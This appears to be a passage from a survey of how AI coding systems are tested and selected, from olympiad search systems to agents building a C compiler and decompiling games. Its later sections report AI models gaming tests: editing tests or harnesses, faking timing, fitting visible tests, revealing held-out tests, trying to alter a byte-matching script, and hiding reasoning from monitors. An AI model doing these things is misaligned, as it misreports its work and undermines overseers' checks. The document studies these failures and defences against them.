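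Iyengar also recommends stopping work on a task as soon as one program passes and using the remaining computation on unsolved tasks. Under the formula, further samples can't make the accepted program more likely to be correct. In simulations on CodeContests, stopping early raised the success rate by about half a percentage point with the same total computation. However, it removes the chance to compare several accepted programs, which is how AlphaCode's clustering gained a few points. It therefore suits searches that have no good way to choose among accepted programs.

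The tests need to be re-evaluated whenever the model changes, because a stronger model's incorrect programs are more likely to pass them. This requires tasks with known correct answers. Someone with a single new request has no such tasks, so they can't tell in advance whether another thousand samples are worth drawing.

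## 2025: reasoning models that search and test on their own

AlphaCode's designers decided how many programs to sample, how to filter them and which to submit. The model only wrote programs. In 2025, OpenAI reported better contest results from a *reasoning model*, a language model trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. This model did much of the checking itself while working on a single answer.

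### Training a model against tests

The training method is reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at a problem, a computer runs each program on the problem's tests, and training makes the attempts that passed more likely. Over thousands of problems, habits that tend to produce passing programs, such as looking for mistakes, become more common.

*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes doing this with a small model. At each step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 64 contest problems. Each attempt scored 1 for full credit and 0 otherwise, and the method compared that score with the average of the other 15 attempts at the same problem. If four of the 16 pass, a passing attempt beats the average by 1 − 3/15 = 0.8, and a failing one falls short by 4/15, or about 0.27. If all 16 pass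 or all 16 fail, the model learns nothing from that problem.

This filtering happens before any user makes a request, so users can benefit without supplying tests. But training also rewards wrong programs that pass, so a weak test can train the model to repeat a mistake instead of just letting through one bad program. Ficek and colleagues therefore checked that known correct solutions passed each problem's tests and that known wrong ones failed. They collected 22,000 problems, selected 4,000 with reliable tests, and kept the 3,219 whose tests ran fast enough.

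### Ten thousand programs for each subtask

OpenAI first combined this training with a large search. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) describes o1-ioi, a version of OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, with extra reinforcement learning on programming. OpenAI built it for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students.

The olympiad has six problems worth 100 points each. Each problem has several subtasks, such as easier versions with smaller inputs, and contestants keep their best score on each subtask. They may submit up to 50 programs per problem.

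o1-ioi could run and correct its programs while reasoning, but OpenAI still built an elaborate search around it:

1. The system split each problem into its subtasks and sampled 10,000 programs for each one.
2. The model wrote programs that generate random test inputs. It also wrote *validators*, programs that check whether an input obeys the rules. The system kept an input if at least 75% of the validators accepted it.
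3. The system ran every candidate on 256 of these inputs and clustered the candidates that gave the same outputs on all of them.
4. It scored the candidates using a trained scoring model, their errors on the generated inputs and their failures on the public examples. It ranked each cluster by its average score, minus a penalty for every program already submitted from it.
5. It submitted up to 50 programs per problem, taking the subtasks in turn from the hardest, and stopped working on a subtask once it had full marks.

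OpenAI tuned the weights in step 4 on problems from earlier olympiads. Once the judge had accepted a program for an easy subtask, the system in effect used it as a reference implementation and discarded programs for harder versions if they gave different answers on the easy inputs.

o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, about level with the median contestant. Fifty random programs per problem would have scored 156 on average. When OpenAI allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, the score was 362, just above the gold-medal line of about 360.

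The samples therefore included enough good programs for a gold medal, but the selection strategy gained only 57 of the 206 points available. It missed the other 149 because it lacked the judge's tests, and the test inputs the model wrote came without correct outputs.

### A slow program that checks a fast one

OpenAI's next model, o3, was trained with much more reinforcement learning. After the contest, OpenAI tried it on the same six problems, drawing 1,024 programs for each and submitting the 50 that had taken the most computation to generate. OpenAI did not cluster the programs or split the problems into subtasks. o3 scored 395.64, enough for a gold medal, within the normal limit of 50 submissions. Its training data ended before the contest, and OpenAI also searched the data for the problems.

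On simulated contests from Codeforces, the improvement was even clearer.

| System | Codeforces rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi, without outside selection | 1807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi, rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2092 | 96th |
| o1-ioi, full strategy | 2214 | 98th |
| o3 | 2724 | 99.8th |

Filtering on the public tests, which people had written, added 285 points, and the rest of the hand-built strategy added 122. Without hand-built selection, o3 then scored 510 points above the full strategy. o3 was a better model to begin with, so this doesn't rule out that hand-built selection would have helped it too.

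o3's own reasoning included some of the methods that OpenAI's engineers had built by hand. When an answer was hard to check, o3 often wrote a second program that was slow but simple, then compared the two programs' outputs on small inputs. In OpenAI's example, the inputs are random strings of up to four letters, each an "a" or a "b". The slow program lists all the possible answers in order, and the test checks that the fast program finds the first, one near the middle, and the last. The test makes at most 30 comparisons.

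The slow program is an oracle that o3 writes from the problem statement, which works well when the statement is as exact as a contest's. To find the middle value of a list, for example, the slow program could try every ordering until it found the sorted one. Comparing its output with a fast program's would catch a sorting mistake, but not a wrong guess about lists of even length if both programs made the same guess.

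Small inputs also can't show whether the fast program is fast enough, or whether it fails on very large numbers, as D'Aprano's variance function did. Much ordinary software has no slow, obviously correct version to compare with, since trying every possibility doesn't help anyone decide, for example, how a web page should look.

### Large searches with weaker models

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a search, much like o3's, that was used on the 2025 olympiad. The system sampled 500 programs per problem, discarded those that failed the examples or came with a statement that the model could not solve the problem, and submitted the 50 with the longest reasoning. Ficek and colleagues list the result among the gold-medal scores.

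That rule doesn't suit every model. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) used gpt-oss-120b, a model anyone can download, to generate 5,000 programs for each of the 39 subtasks in the 2025 olympiad. They then compared several ways of choosing the 50 submissions per problem.

| Selection rule | Score out of 600 |
|---|---|
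| Longest reasoning | 277 |
| Largest clusters first | 300 |
| Random | 300 |
| Clusters whose outputs were most common overall | 314 |
| GenCluster | 447 |

Choosing the program with the longest reasoning did worse than choosing at random. Starting with the largest clusters, which had worked best for AlphaCode, was no better than random. Samadi and colleagues explain that the model rarely writes a correct program for such hard problems, so a majority vote is unlikely to pick one.

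GenCluster, their own method, also clusters programs by their outputs on model-written inputs. It then enters the program with the longest reasoning from each cluster in a tournament, where the model reads two programs at a time and picks the better one. Each cluster plays ten matches, and the clusters are ranked by wins. Comparing programs side by side evidently gave the model information that counting votes did not, though Samadi and colleagues warn that style or length may sway the model's choice. Playing more than ten matches per cluster hardly helped.

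GenCluster's score rose with more samples, from 332 with 50 programs per subtask to 446.75 with 5,000, against a gold-medal line of 438.3. That is a narrow margin for a single run, which used about 14.6 billion *tokens* (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), half of them for the tournament. The gap between GenCluster's score and what it would have earned with unlimited submissions also grew with the number of samples, as it had for earlier systems. Using more test inputs made the clusters purer but also produced more of them to choose from.

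### Using the judge's scores to write better programs

GenCluster and o1-ioi used the judge's replies mainly to decide what to submit next. GenCorrect, the method of Ficek and colleagues, also uses them to write new programs. The model writes up to 200 programs for a problem, and the system submits ten that differ from one another. The judge returns a score for each subtask. In the next round, the system gives the model the best scores so far and a few earlier programs, and instructs it to work on a subtask it hasn't fully solved. The system uses up the 50 submissions in five rounds.

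On the 2025 olympiad, this raised the score of a 30-billion-parameter model from 361 after one round to 468 after five, and that of a 550-billion-parameter model from 344 to 502. Some of the gain probably came just from making 40 more submissions. Still, the larger model would have scored 505 if the judge had tested every program in a single batch of 200, only three points more than it scored with feedback on 50 well-chosen programs.

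How detailed the feedback is seems to matter. At the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), for university teams, the judge reports only whether a program solves the whole problem. There the larger model went from solving 9.0 of the 12 problems to 9.6 and stopped improving after two rounds. Ficek and colleagues suggest that a yes or no gives the model less information than a set of subtask scores.

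Human contestants get the same replies at the olympiad, so using them is fair. But fifty replies from a judge with a full set of hidden tests help a great deal, and someone with a new request has no such judge. In TiCoder, the user has to give the replies, and would soon tire of checking programs for 39 subtasks.

Some systems rely on the judge much more heavily. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports solving 10 of the 12 problems from the 2025 ICPC finals with up to 1,000 programs each, eight of them within 100 submissions. In the five-hour contest, each wrong submission before a correct one adds 20 minutes to a team's time, so solving a problem on the 100th submission would add 33 hours in penalties.

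Most of the small model's gain from training came from imitation. With a single attempt at each problem in the 2025 olympiad, it scored 130 points at first, 280 after imitating 1.2 million worked solutions from a stronger reasoning model, and 291 after reinforcement learning. GenCorrect then raised the score to 468. Reinforcement learning against tests may matter most for the strongest models, which have no better model to imitate.

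### Contest results in 2026

Ficek and colleagues ran the larger model during the August 2026 olympiad, with the same time limit and 50 submissions per problem as the contestants, and no internet. It scored 535.4. The human winner, Xu Qiwen, scored 498.27, according to People's Daily Online's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026). The run was unofficial and the organisers didn't supervise it. The model also had far greater resources than the contestants, using up to 760 GPUs, the chips that run such models.

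For this run, the team compressed the model so that it generated output 3.7 times as fast, though its single-attempt score on the 2025 olympiad fell from 59.4% to 52.8%. They judged that the extra attempts were worth using a worse model. They also sampled 1,000 programs in the last round instead of 200, and ranked them using inputs and a scoring script that were both written by a model. This may not have mattered much, since five later runs with the ordinary method averaged 521.72 and ranged from 495 to 546.

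In July 2026, an OpenAI system beat all 12 human finalists at the AtCoder World Tour Finals in Tokyo, one of the hardest programming contests. It solved all five problems in the algorithm division, including two that no finalist solved, and also won the division where programs compete for the best score on an open-ended task (Understanding AI, *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition*, 2026). A year earlier, a person had narrowly won the open-ended division, and OpenAI's models weren't good enough to enter the algorithm division.

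OpenAI's Borys Minaiev described the system as a model with a small "harness", a surrounding program that lets it use more computation (The Decoder, *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*, 2026). A small harness can still run a very large search. One problem took about three hours and several failed attempts, so at least some of the computation was needed.

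At the 2025 ICPC finals, OpenAI's models solved all 12 problems. GPT-5 solved 11, and an experimental model solved the last one after nine submissions.

### Who wrote the tests

AlphaCode sampled up to a million programs per problem, while o3 sampled 1,024 and did far better. Better models need less external filtering, at least on contest problems. But people wrote the tests used to train and score these models. Ficek and colleagues collected their 22,000 problems from two decades of competitions and from online sites. As with Prophet, users benefit from other people's work without adding to it.

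Ficek and colleagues say that their findings may not apply outside contests, but OpenAI offers some evidence that reasoning helps there too. HackerRank Astra is a set of 65 programming tasks modelled on real projects, with no public tests to filter on. o1 solved 64% of them on its first attempt, more than OpenAI's earlier models. o3 also did much better than o1 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. OpenAI first had people check those issues to deal with unclear descriptions and tests that rejected correct fixes, but few users have anyone to do that for their own requests.

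## 2025 to 2026: models that pass tests without doing the task

Reinforcement learning against tests, which OpenAI used to train o3, rewards any attempt that passes. Usually that attempt is a working program, but a model can also pass by storing the expected answers, editing the tests or finding somebody else's solution. This is *gaming the tests*, or passing them without doing the requested task. It is a form of *reward hacking*, which means scoring well in a way that the people who set up the score didn't want.

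### How a lucky pass becomes a habit

Training can encourage gaming the tests most strongly on the hardest problems, where no attempt passes by doing the task. Suppose Ficek and colleagues' model makes 16 attempts at a problem, and 15 fail while one passes only because it detects the test inputs. That attempt scores a full point above the average of the others, the largest margin possible.

Under the ceiling formula, the ceiling is 83% for a model that is right 20% of the time and tests that pass 5% of its wrong programs. If training led the model to get half of its wrong programs past the same tests, the ceiling would fall to 33%.

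GenProg also kept whatever passed, but it started afresh on each bug, while a trained model takes its habits along to the next task.

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) quotes reasoning that OpenAI's models wrote during training, which Bowen Baker and colleagues published in March 2025. One model wrote about making a checking function always report success. Another wrote "Let's hack" in a plan to skip the real work, since the tests checked only whether the program finished normally.

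### Fitting the tests, changing them or looking up the answer

A program can fit the visible tests and nothing else. A program meant to find the middle value of a list could return 2 for [3, 1, 2] and [2, 9, 1], and the first number for any other list. It would pass all three earlier tests, but a few held-out tests would expose it.

A model can also change the tests or the *test harness*, which is the software that runs them and records the score. It might rewrite an expected answer, or change what counts as equal so that every comparison succeeds. Adding tests doesn't help if the model can disable those too, but running an untouched copy of the tests somewhere else often helps.

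Looking up the answer is different, because the program may be good. A model fixing a bug might find the official fix online or in a later version of the project. Held-out tests can't catch this, and a user who just wants the bug fixed may not mind. The repair system CodePhage copied code from other programs on purpose. But when a model looks up the answer, its score overstates its ability to solve problems, and training strengthens a habit that won't help with a request nobody has answered before.

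### What METR saw o3 do

METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, has caught models changing tests or scoring code and getting hold of existing answers. Its *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a task in which o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. o3's program found and returned the correct answer that the scoring software had already computed, and interfered with the timing so that it seemed to take almost no time.

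o3 gamed 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, a set of software tasks. Gaming was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which works out at about 30% of runs. On one RE-Bench task, o3 did it every time. METR suggests that this was because o3 could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, though the tasks were also harder and the surrounding software was different.

These rates may be too low. METR looked for suspiciously high scores on RE-Bench and had another model read the HCAST runs, then checked the flagged runs by hand. When it tried both methods on a set of runs by an older Claude model, each missed cases that the other found.

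o3 often seemed to know that it wasn't doing what the user wanted. After it had planned the trick with the graphics chip, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, it reliably answered yes.

Telling o3 not to cheat made little difference on one task. It planned to game the scoring in 16 of 20 runs with the original prompt, 16 when told not to cheat, 14 when told not to reward hack, and 19 when told to use only methods that the designer probably intended. With 20 runs per prompt, these differences could easily be due to chance. METR paid people for high scores, but knew of only one person who had gamed its tasks in a similar way.

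### Tests that no honest program can pass

On ordinary tasks, somebody has to read the code to tell whether a model gamed the tests or found a clever solution. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, avoided this by making tests that contradict the task. In one version, they changed a single expected answer, much like making the test on [2, 9, 1] expect 3. In the other, they kept the original test and added a second that contradicted it. They told the models to follow the written task, to stop and explain if a test was wrong, and not to edit the tests. Any pass therefore meant the model had ignored the instructions.

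A language model altered the tests for 103 hard contest problems and 349 real software issues from SWE-bench Verified. For the software issues, Zhong and colleagues checked that both the official fix and an empty fix failed the altered tests.

When one expected answer in the tests was altered, GPT-5 passed 76% of the software issues but only 2.9% of the contest problems. The table gives the rates for software issues with contradictory tests.

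| | GPT-5 | o3 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict instructions | 54% | 49% | 50% |
| Looser instructions | 66% | not given | 55% |
| Strict instructions, with a way to flag the task and quit | 9% | 12% | smaller fall |

Some of this gaming is easier to excuse. If a single test contradicts the prose, the user might have made the mistake in the prose. Zhong and colleagues even asked the model, in the loosest prompt they tried on the contest problems, to follow the specification and pass all the tests, which was impossible. But that excuse doesn't apply when a model is given contradictory tests and strict instructions to stop.

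The models also gamed the tests in different ways. On the issues with contradictory tests, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests. GPT-5 and o3 also redefined equality, recognised particular tests, or counted how many times the program had run so that it could give a different answer the second time. Models gamed the easier software issues more often. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a model must understand a large project fairly well to find a shortcut.

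Instructions made much more difference here than in METR's experiment. On contest problems with contradictory tests, the strictest prompt cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1% and o3's from over 85% to 33%. It may have worked better because it gave the model the alternative of stopping to explain the problem, while METR's prompts only ruled out cheating. The models and tasks also differed, however.

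Hiding the tests cut cheating almost to zero, but the models then solved fewer of the original issues. Letting them read the tests but not edit them brought the honest success rate back up. Read-only access helped most with Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests, but it couldn't prevent a model from writing a program that recognises the tests.

### Rates in 2026

A year after its report on o3, METR (2026) detected more gaming by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one case, the model hid code in its early submissions to reveal the held-out tests.

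GPT-5.6 Sol gamed some of its test runs, which made its ability hard to measure. METR estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with 50% success. If gamed runs count as failures, the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol is about 11 hours. If they count as successes, it is over 270 hours, which is beyond what the tasks can measure reliably. Leaving them out gives 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400. METR doesn't trust any of these numbers, but other evidence suggested that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals.

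According to Rogero, the coding company Cursor used a model to review 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software issues. The model classified 63% of the successful runs as having retrieved a known solution.

*Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's tests, reports that Claude Mythos Preview gamed 37.5% of coding problems that were impossible to solve honestly, and 20.0% when instructed not to. The rates for the older Claude Opus 4.6 were 45.0% and 37.5%.

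The lowest rates come from Anthropic's records of its own training, reported in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic used a model to search for training episodes in which Mythos had obtained answers or hidden tests from outside the task and was rewarded for it. In a large group of coding environments, this happened in about 0.06% of episodes, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier Claude models. Attempts were far more common. In a set of environments shared by the recent models, the reviewing model flagged attempts in 20% to 28% of each model's episodes.

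Rewarded cheating was therefore rare, though Anthropic looked only for models finding answers, not for models fitting their code to visible tests. A training run with a million such episodes would still reward cheating in about 600. The other rates are much higher partly because impossible tasks cannot be passed honestly and many of SWE-bench Pro's fixes are available to copy.

It isn't clear whether stronger models game tests more often. Rogero lists two studies that mostly found they do, though the exceptions were Claude models in one and GPT models in the other. A third study on the list, SpecBench, found the opposite.

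### A verifier that also watches how the model works

Wei argued that many programs are easier to check than to write. *The Verification Horizon* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba, argues that this is reversing for coding agents. It says that a good verifier for training needs three properties:

- *Scalability* means that it can judge enough programs cheaply.
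- *Faithfulness* is how much of the user's intent its judgments reflect.
- *Robustness* means that its judgments stay accurate on unusual programs and as the model gets better at satisfying it.

The Qwen team says that most verifiers have only two of three properties: scalability, faithfulness to the user's intent, and robustness to exploitation. Tests are easy to scale and fairly robust but cover little of what users want. Models acting as judges also scale easily and can consider more of the user's intent, but other models learn to exploit them. Human experts are faithful and robust, but there aren't enough of them. The team's own results suggest that tests are less robust than this.

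The team trained its models on software issues taken from GitHub. Each came with an official fix and tests that failed before the fix and passed after it. This shows that the tests can detect the fix, but not that they match the written instructions. Some instructions were only a few words long, or referred to a private Slack discussion. Some tests passed only if the code repeated a spelling mistake from the official fix. Tasks like these are accidental versions of those in ImpossibleBench, because a model that follows the instructions exactly may still fail the tests.

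To find such tasks, the team had a model explore each project and judge whether the instructions were clear and whether the tests matched them. The team compared these judgements with human labels using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 100. A majority vote of three judgements scored 93.8 on clarity but only 75.0 on whether the tests matched. Giving the model labelled examples and the official fix, written by a human programmer, raised the score for matching tests to 81.2 but lowered the clarity score to 90.8.

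Bad tasks were especially common among those the team's model never solved, so some apparently difficult problems were just badly specified. After the team removed the tasks the judge had rejected, training produced better results on two of three benchmarks and similar results on the third.

The team had also removed later versions of each project, which might contain the fix, and cut off internet access for tasks that didn't need it. The team then had a model review its coding agent's behavior in training.

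| Behaviour | Share of runs | Of these, passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | 100% | 59.99% |
| Searching the project's history | 21.11% | 56.55% |
| Tampering with expected answers | 3.69% | 47.29% |
| Tampering with the test harness | 8.25% | 41.47% |
| Fitting the visible tests | 30.00% | 51.62% |
| Writing the fix with the evaluator in mind | 8.78% | 56.39% |
| Retrieving a finished solution | 4.32% | 72.34% |
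| Looking up a fix elsewhere | 7.03% | 61.69% |

Only the last two behaviours correlated with a higher pass rate, and all the correlations were weak. The team concludes that its precautions had made the other behaviours less rewarding. That is plausible, but an agent may also start tampering with tests because it is already failing, in which case the low pass rates are poor evidence of whether tampering helps.

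The team then added a monitor during training. It recorded the agent's commands, internet use and edits, and reduced the reward when these matched a known trick, such as opening the original fix. After each stretch of training, a reviewing model read runs that had passed the tests or set off the monitor, and the team added new tricks that recurred to the monitor. The table gives average results on three versions of SWE-bench, and its third row is the sum of the first two.

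| | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, not flagged ("clean") | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed, but flagged | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |
| Flagged, whether or not it passed | 37.76% | 1.31% |

The total pass rate fell by nearly eight points. Anyone comparing the two models by test results alone would have chosen the one that gamed the tests far more. Without the monitor, the pass rate could keep rising during training while the share of clean solutions fell.

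"Clean" means only that the monitor found nothing, and the second model had been trained to avoid triggering it. Some of the 20-point gain could therefore be gaming that the monitor missed. The reviewing model probably limited this by continuing to read successful runs for new tricks, but the team doesn't report a check by an independent monitor or by people. The 40.22% may also understate the first model's ability, since it might have solved some of the flagged issues without gaming the tests.

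### Other judges, and how models exploit them

Tests can't check whether a web page looks right, so the Qwen team first had a model judge pages by reading the code and looking at screenshots. The model in training learned to raise its score by writing longer and longer code. This didn't happen with a judge that used a browser to click through the page and scored the results.

The team also trained on 535,737 exchanges between its company's engineers and a coding assistant. A model labelled 76.6% of the engineers' replies as neutral, 20.0% as negative and 3.5% as positive. The engineers' criticism during ordinary work made the specification more precise without requiring them to write tests. Training the model to avoid the behaviour they criticised raised its score on SWE-bench Verified to 59.8%, compared with 54.2% for plain imitation of the same conversations.

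For whole projects, the team had an agent write a checklist from the specification and examine the finished code. This evaluator sometimes skipped running the code, fixed it before grading it, or made excuses for its failures. The team needed the projects' original tests to measure how often the evaluator picked the best of up to four projects. More detailed instructions at first raised that rate from 57.9% to 67.4%, but adding still more rules lowered it to 59.6%.

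### Does every fixed reward stop working?

The Qwen team concludes that no fixed reward can stay effective as models improve, so the verifier has to keep improving too. Its experiment compared a monitor that the team kept updating with no monitor at all, so it doesn't quite test this claim. A test would also need a fixed monitor, to see whether gaming came back.

Anthropic's experience is better evidence. About half of the environments in which its models learned to operate a computer either rewarded gaming or made it possible. Anthropic had tried to break new environments before using them, but the older models it used for this couldn't find some of the tricks, and it hadn't rechecked old environments after improving its methods. Anthropic also says that reducing reward hacking in training becomes harder as models advance. GPT-5.6 Sol's success in revealing held-out tests also supports this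 conclusion.

The claim goes too far as a universal rule, though. The team cites a theorem that no general procedure can decide every question about what programs do, but a proof checker only has to reject any program that comes without a valid proof. With a complete specification, a reward based on that check could stay fixed however good the model became, as long as the model couldn't tamper with the checker. The difficulty would be writing the specification, which most users don't have.

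Gaming doesn't necessarily increase with every new model. Mythos 5.1 had a lower rate of rewarded cheating than any earlier Claude model in the comparison. But each of those models trained on a different mix of environments, so this doesn't show that a fixed reward kept working. The evidence better supports the more limited claim that people need to recheck tests with each stronger model. Anthropic found that weaker models can do some of this checking in advance if they get much more computing time to look for tricks.

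### How much human work the remedies need

Making tests read-only takes almost no work. Hiding them takes more, because somebody has to add to the instructions any details that the model could otherwise learn only from the tests. If the hidden tests require something that the instructions leave out, they will reject programs that follow the instructions.

A paragraph telling the model to stop when a test looks wrong can be reused for thousands of tasks. Zhong and colleagues needed many rounds of trial and error to write theirs, and it worked much better for GPT-5 than for o3. Each time a model stops, a person has to decide whether the test or the request is wrong, which depends on what was intended. If the model had gamed the test instead, the need for that decision would have been hidden.

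Monitoring can require the most time from experts. METR's methods raised so many false alarms that people had to review the flagged runs, and in some cases someone who knew the task had to read them carefully. Models can do some of this work, but they miss many cases. In Zhong and colleagues' study, monitors caught 86% to 89% of gaming on contest problems, but only 42% to 65% on software issues. In one missed case, the task was to replace outdated setting names, but an altered test still required the old name to take priority. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code to pass that test and described it as "backward compatibility", and the monitor accepted that explanation.

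Punishing a model whenever a monitor catches it can also make the monitor less useful. Rogero reports that Baker and colleagues found such training can lead models to hide their reasoning and keep cheating. The Qwen team monitored actions, which are harder to disguise than reasoning, but METR's warning about subtler cheating could still apply. METR suggests using the monitor to find weaknesses in the scoring software and fixing them, without punishing the model. Engineers then have to repair each weakness as it appears, much as Qi and colleagues had to repair GenProg's test scripts.

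## 2026: agents that build whole systems against a test suite

By 2026, developers were letting coding agents work for weeks on programs of 100,000 lines or more, with a test suite as the main check. These agents make a change, run the tests, fix what broke and move on to the next change, rather than writing thousands of complete programs and throwing most of them away. They therefore avoid the huge growth in the number of samples that Davis predicted for longer programs.

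### A C compiler for $20,000

A compiler translates the code that programmers write into instructions that a processor can run. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote one for the language C in early 2026. The work took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000. The 100,000-line compiler can build a working version of Linux for three processor families. It also compiles the database PostgreSQL, the video software FFmpeg and the game Doom, and passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

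Carlini, who had also worked on ImpossibleBench, gave the agents little direction. The goal was to write a compiler from scratch that was compatible with GCC, the standard C compiler, and could compile Linux. Carlini specified some of the design but not how to build it. Each agent ran in a loop, and when it finished a task, a new session started and chose another. No agent was in charge of the others, and each claimed a task by putting a text file in a shared folder.

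Most of Carlini's own work went into the tests and the tools around the agents. Carlini writes that the verifier has to be "nearly perfect, otherwise Claude will solve the wrong problem". Carlini borrowed good existing test suites for C compilers, wrote scripts to build real open-source programs, and designed new tests to catch mistakes the agents kept making. Near the end, new features often broke old ones, so Carlini added automatic checks to block any change that did this.

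The tests also had to suit the agents. A model can work with only a limited amount of text, so the tests printed a few lines and saved the details to a file. Agents would spend hours running tests, so Carlini added a fast mode that ran a random 1% or 10% of them. Each agent always got the same sample, so it could tell when it had broken something. Different agents got different samples, which together covered the whole suite.

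This worked well while there were hundreds of failing tests, since each agent could take a different one. But compiling Linux is a single huge task. All 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini got them moving again by using GCC as an oracle:

1. The test software compiled most of Linux's files with GCC, chosen at random, and the rest with the new compiler.
2. If the resulting system worked, the new compiler had handled its share of the files well enough.
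3. If it didn't work, the software switched some of those files back to GCC to narrow down where the fault was.
4. Once every file worked in this way, further searches looked for pairs of files that worked separately but failed together.

Each agent now had different files to fix. Using GCC had turned one test of the whole system into many tests of its parts, and nobody had to work out the correct machine code for any file.

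### What the compiler's tests missed

The new compiler can't yet replace GCC. It fails on some projects, and the programs it produces are less efficient than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations turned off. On ordinary PCs, Linux needs a piece of start-up code that fits in 32 kilobytes. The new compiler's version took more than 60 kilobytes, so the compiler calls GCC for that part. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these limits, but the fixes frequently broke something else.

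Lattner (2026), who built the widely used C compiler Clang, reviewed the code in *The Claude C Compiler*. Lattner considered the project a real milestone and a "competent textbook implementation", like the early work of a strong undergraduate team. However, several design choices seemed aimed at passing tests instead of solving the general problem. Lattner concluded that the compiler wouldn't work well on programs far outside its test suite, and thought its list of reported bugs confirmed this.

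*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested the compiler with its own set of programs. The compiler passed 97.8% of 46 tests of single language features, but only 83.3% of 299 further tests. Nearly all of the difference came from C programs containing mistakes, which a compiler is supposed to reject. One program passed three numbers to a function that takes two, and another tried to store the word "hello" as a number. The compiler accepted both. The main test suite used in its development, GCC's "torture" suite, checks that valid programs run correctly, so the agents had never needed to make the compiler reject invalid ones.

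The 83.3% is probably flattering, because 150 of the 299 tests came from the torture suite itself. Zhao and colleagues say the compiler passes that whole suite, in which case it passed only about two-thirds of the other 149. (They describe a compiler of 186,000 lines, so they may have tested a later version.)

How much this matters depends on what the compiler is used for. Linux already compiles with GCC, so a compiler that only has to build Linux will rarely encounter such mistakes. Someone writing new C code makes them often and relies on the compiler to point them out. Carlini's request for compatibility with GCC covered both uses, but the tests covered only valid programs.

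### Rebuilding games byte by byte

Hobbyists who study old video games have an even stricter check. In *matching decompilation*, they write source code that compiles to exactly the same bytes as the finished game. This used to take years. Tom's Hardware's *Super Smash Bros Melee gets fully decompiled* reports that one team needed more than six years to decompile the 2001 game, with some help from GPT-6 Astra towards the end. PlayGround.ru's *Исходный код Resident Evil 4 для GameCube полностью декомпилировали с помощью нейросетей* reports that agents have since rebuilt a test version of Resident Evil 4 in under seven days, in 523,000 lines of code, helped by a file that listed the original function names.

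One developer's project shows how much the check contributes, because it began without one. According to Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens to rebuild*, Maurice Heumann had agents reconstruct the source code of a 2009 shooter, Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2. After a month, their code was very readable but "semantically wrong". The agents had invented some logic, left out other parts, and made one simple lookup vastly slower. A reviewing agent let all this through because it had no objective standard to apply and tended to accept changes on the basis of the comments other agents had written to justify them. Heumann tried to rescue the code, but this took longer than starting again would have.

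Heumann then switched to the compiler that had built the original game and wrote a script to compare each rebuilt function with the original, byte by byte. Because memory addresses differ between the two, the script checks what they point to instead. A function that matches is guaranteed to behave like the original, including any bugs.

The agents immediately tried to get round the script. Some pasted machine instructions straight into the source code, which matches the bytes without reconstructing anything. Others repeatedly tried to edit the script so that it would skip their functions. Heumann banned the shortcuts and added an automatic check for changes to the script.

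With those protections in place, cheaper models that had produced "extremely bad results" became useful, because they could keep trying until the bytes matched. After almost two more months, the agents had rebuilt 99% of the functions, and 83% matched exactly. Heumann believes the other 16% also behave correctly and says the game runs flawlessly. The work would have cost $200,000 to $250,000 at the usual price per token, but Heumann estimated that it cost about €1,200 on flat-rate subscriptions.

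Hobbyists want more from decompiled code than a perfect match with the original bytes. *The Unexpected Effectiveness of One-Shot Decompilation with Claude* (Willison, 2025) quotes Chris Lewis, who says good code should also look like something a developer of the period would plausibly have written. The Resident Evil 4 project needed 782 special markers, some of them empty machine instructions, to make the bytes match, and the original programmers would have had no reason to write these markers. The project did uncover the formula behind the game's hidden difficulty setting, which players had been trying to work out for 20 years.

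This gap between matching and understanding caused trouble for decomp.dev, a site that tracked how much of each game hobbyists had matched. Tom's Hardware's *Game decompilation hub freezes leaderboard* reports that the site's creator closed the public rankings, saying AI had turned them into "a hollow numbers game". The percentage used to be a good sign that somebody had worked out how the game was written, which was what the community cared about, but agents could now raise it without that understanding.

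### Inherited specifications

Carlini and Heumann could both make short requests because an exact specification already existed. "GCC-compatible" refers to behaviour that GCC's developers had worked out over decades. In Heumann's project, the specification was the game itself.

STOKE worked the same way in 2012, but it could improve only short pieces of machine code. By 2026, agents could reproduce whole systems, which can save a lot of work when somebody wants a program that behaves like an existing one. Lattner expects AI to take over much of the work of rewriting old software and moving it to new platforms. He sees new inventions as a harder problem because "there is no test suite for an idea that does not exist."

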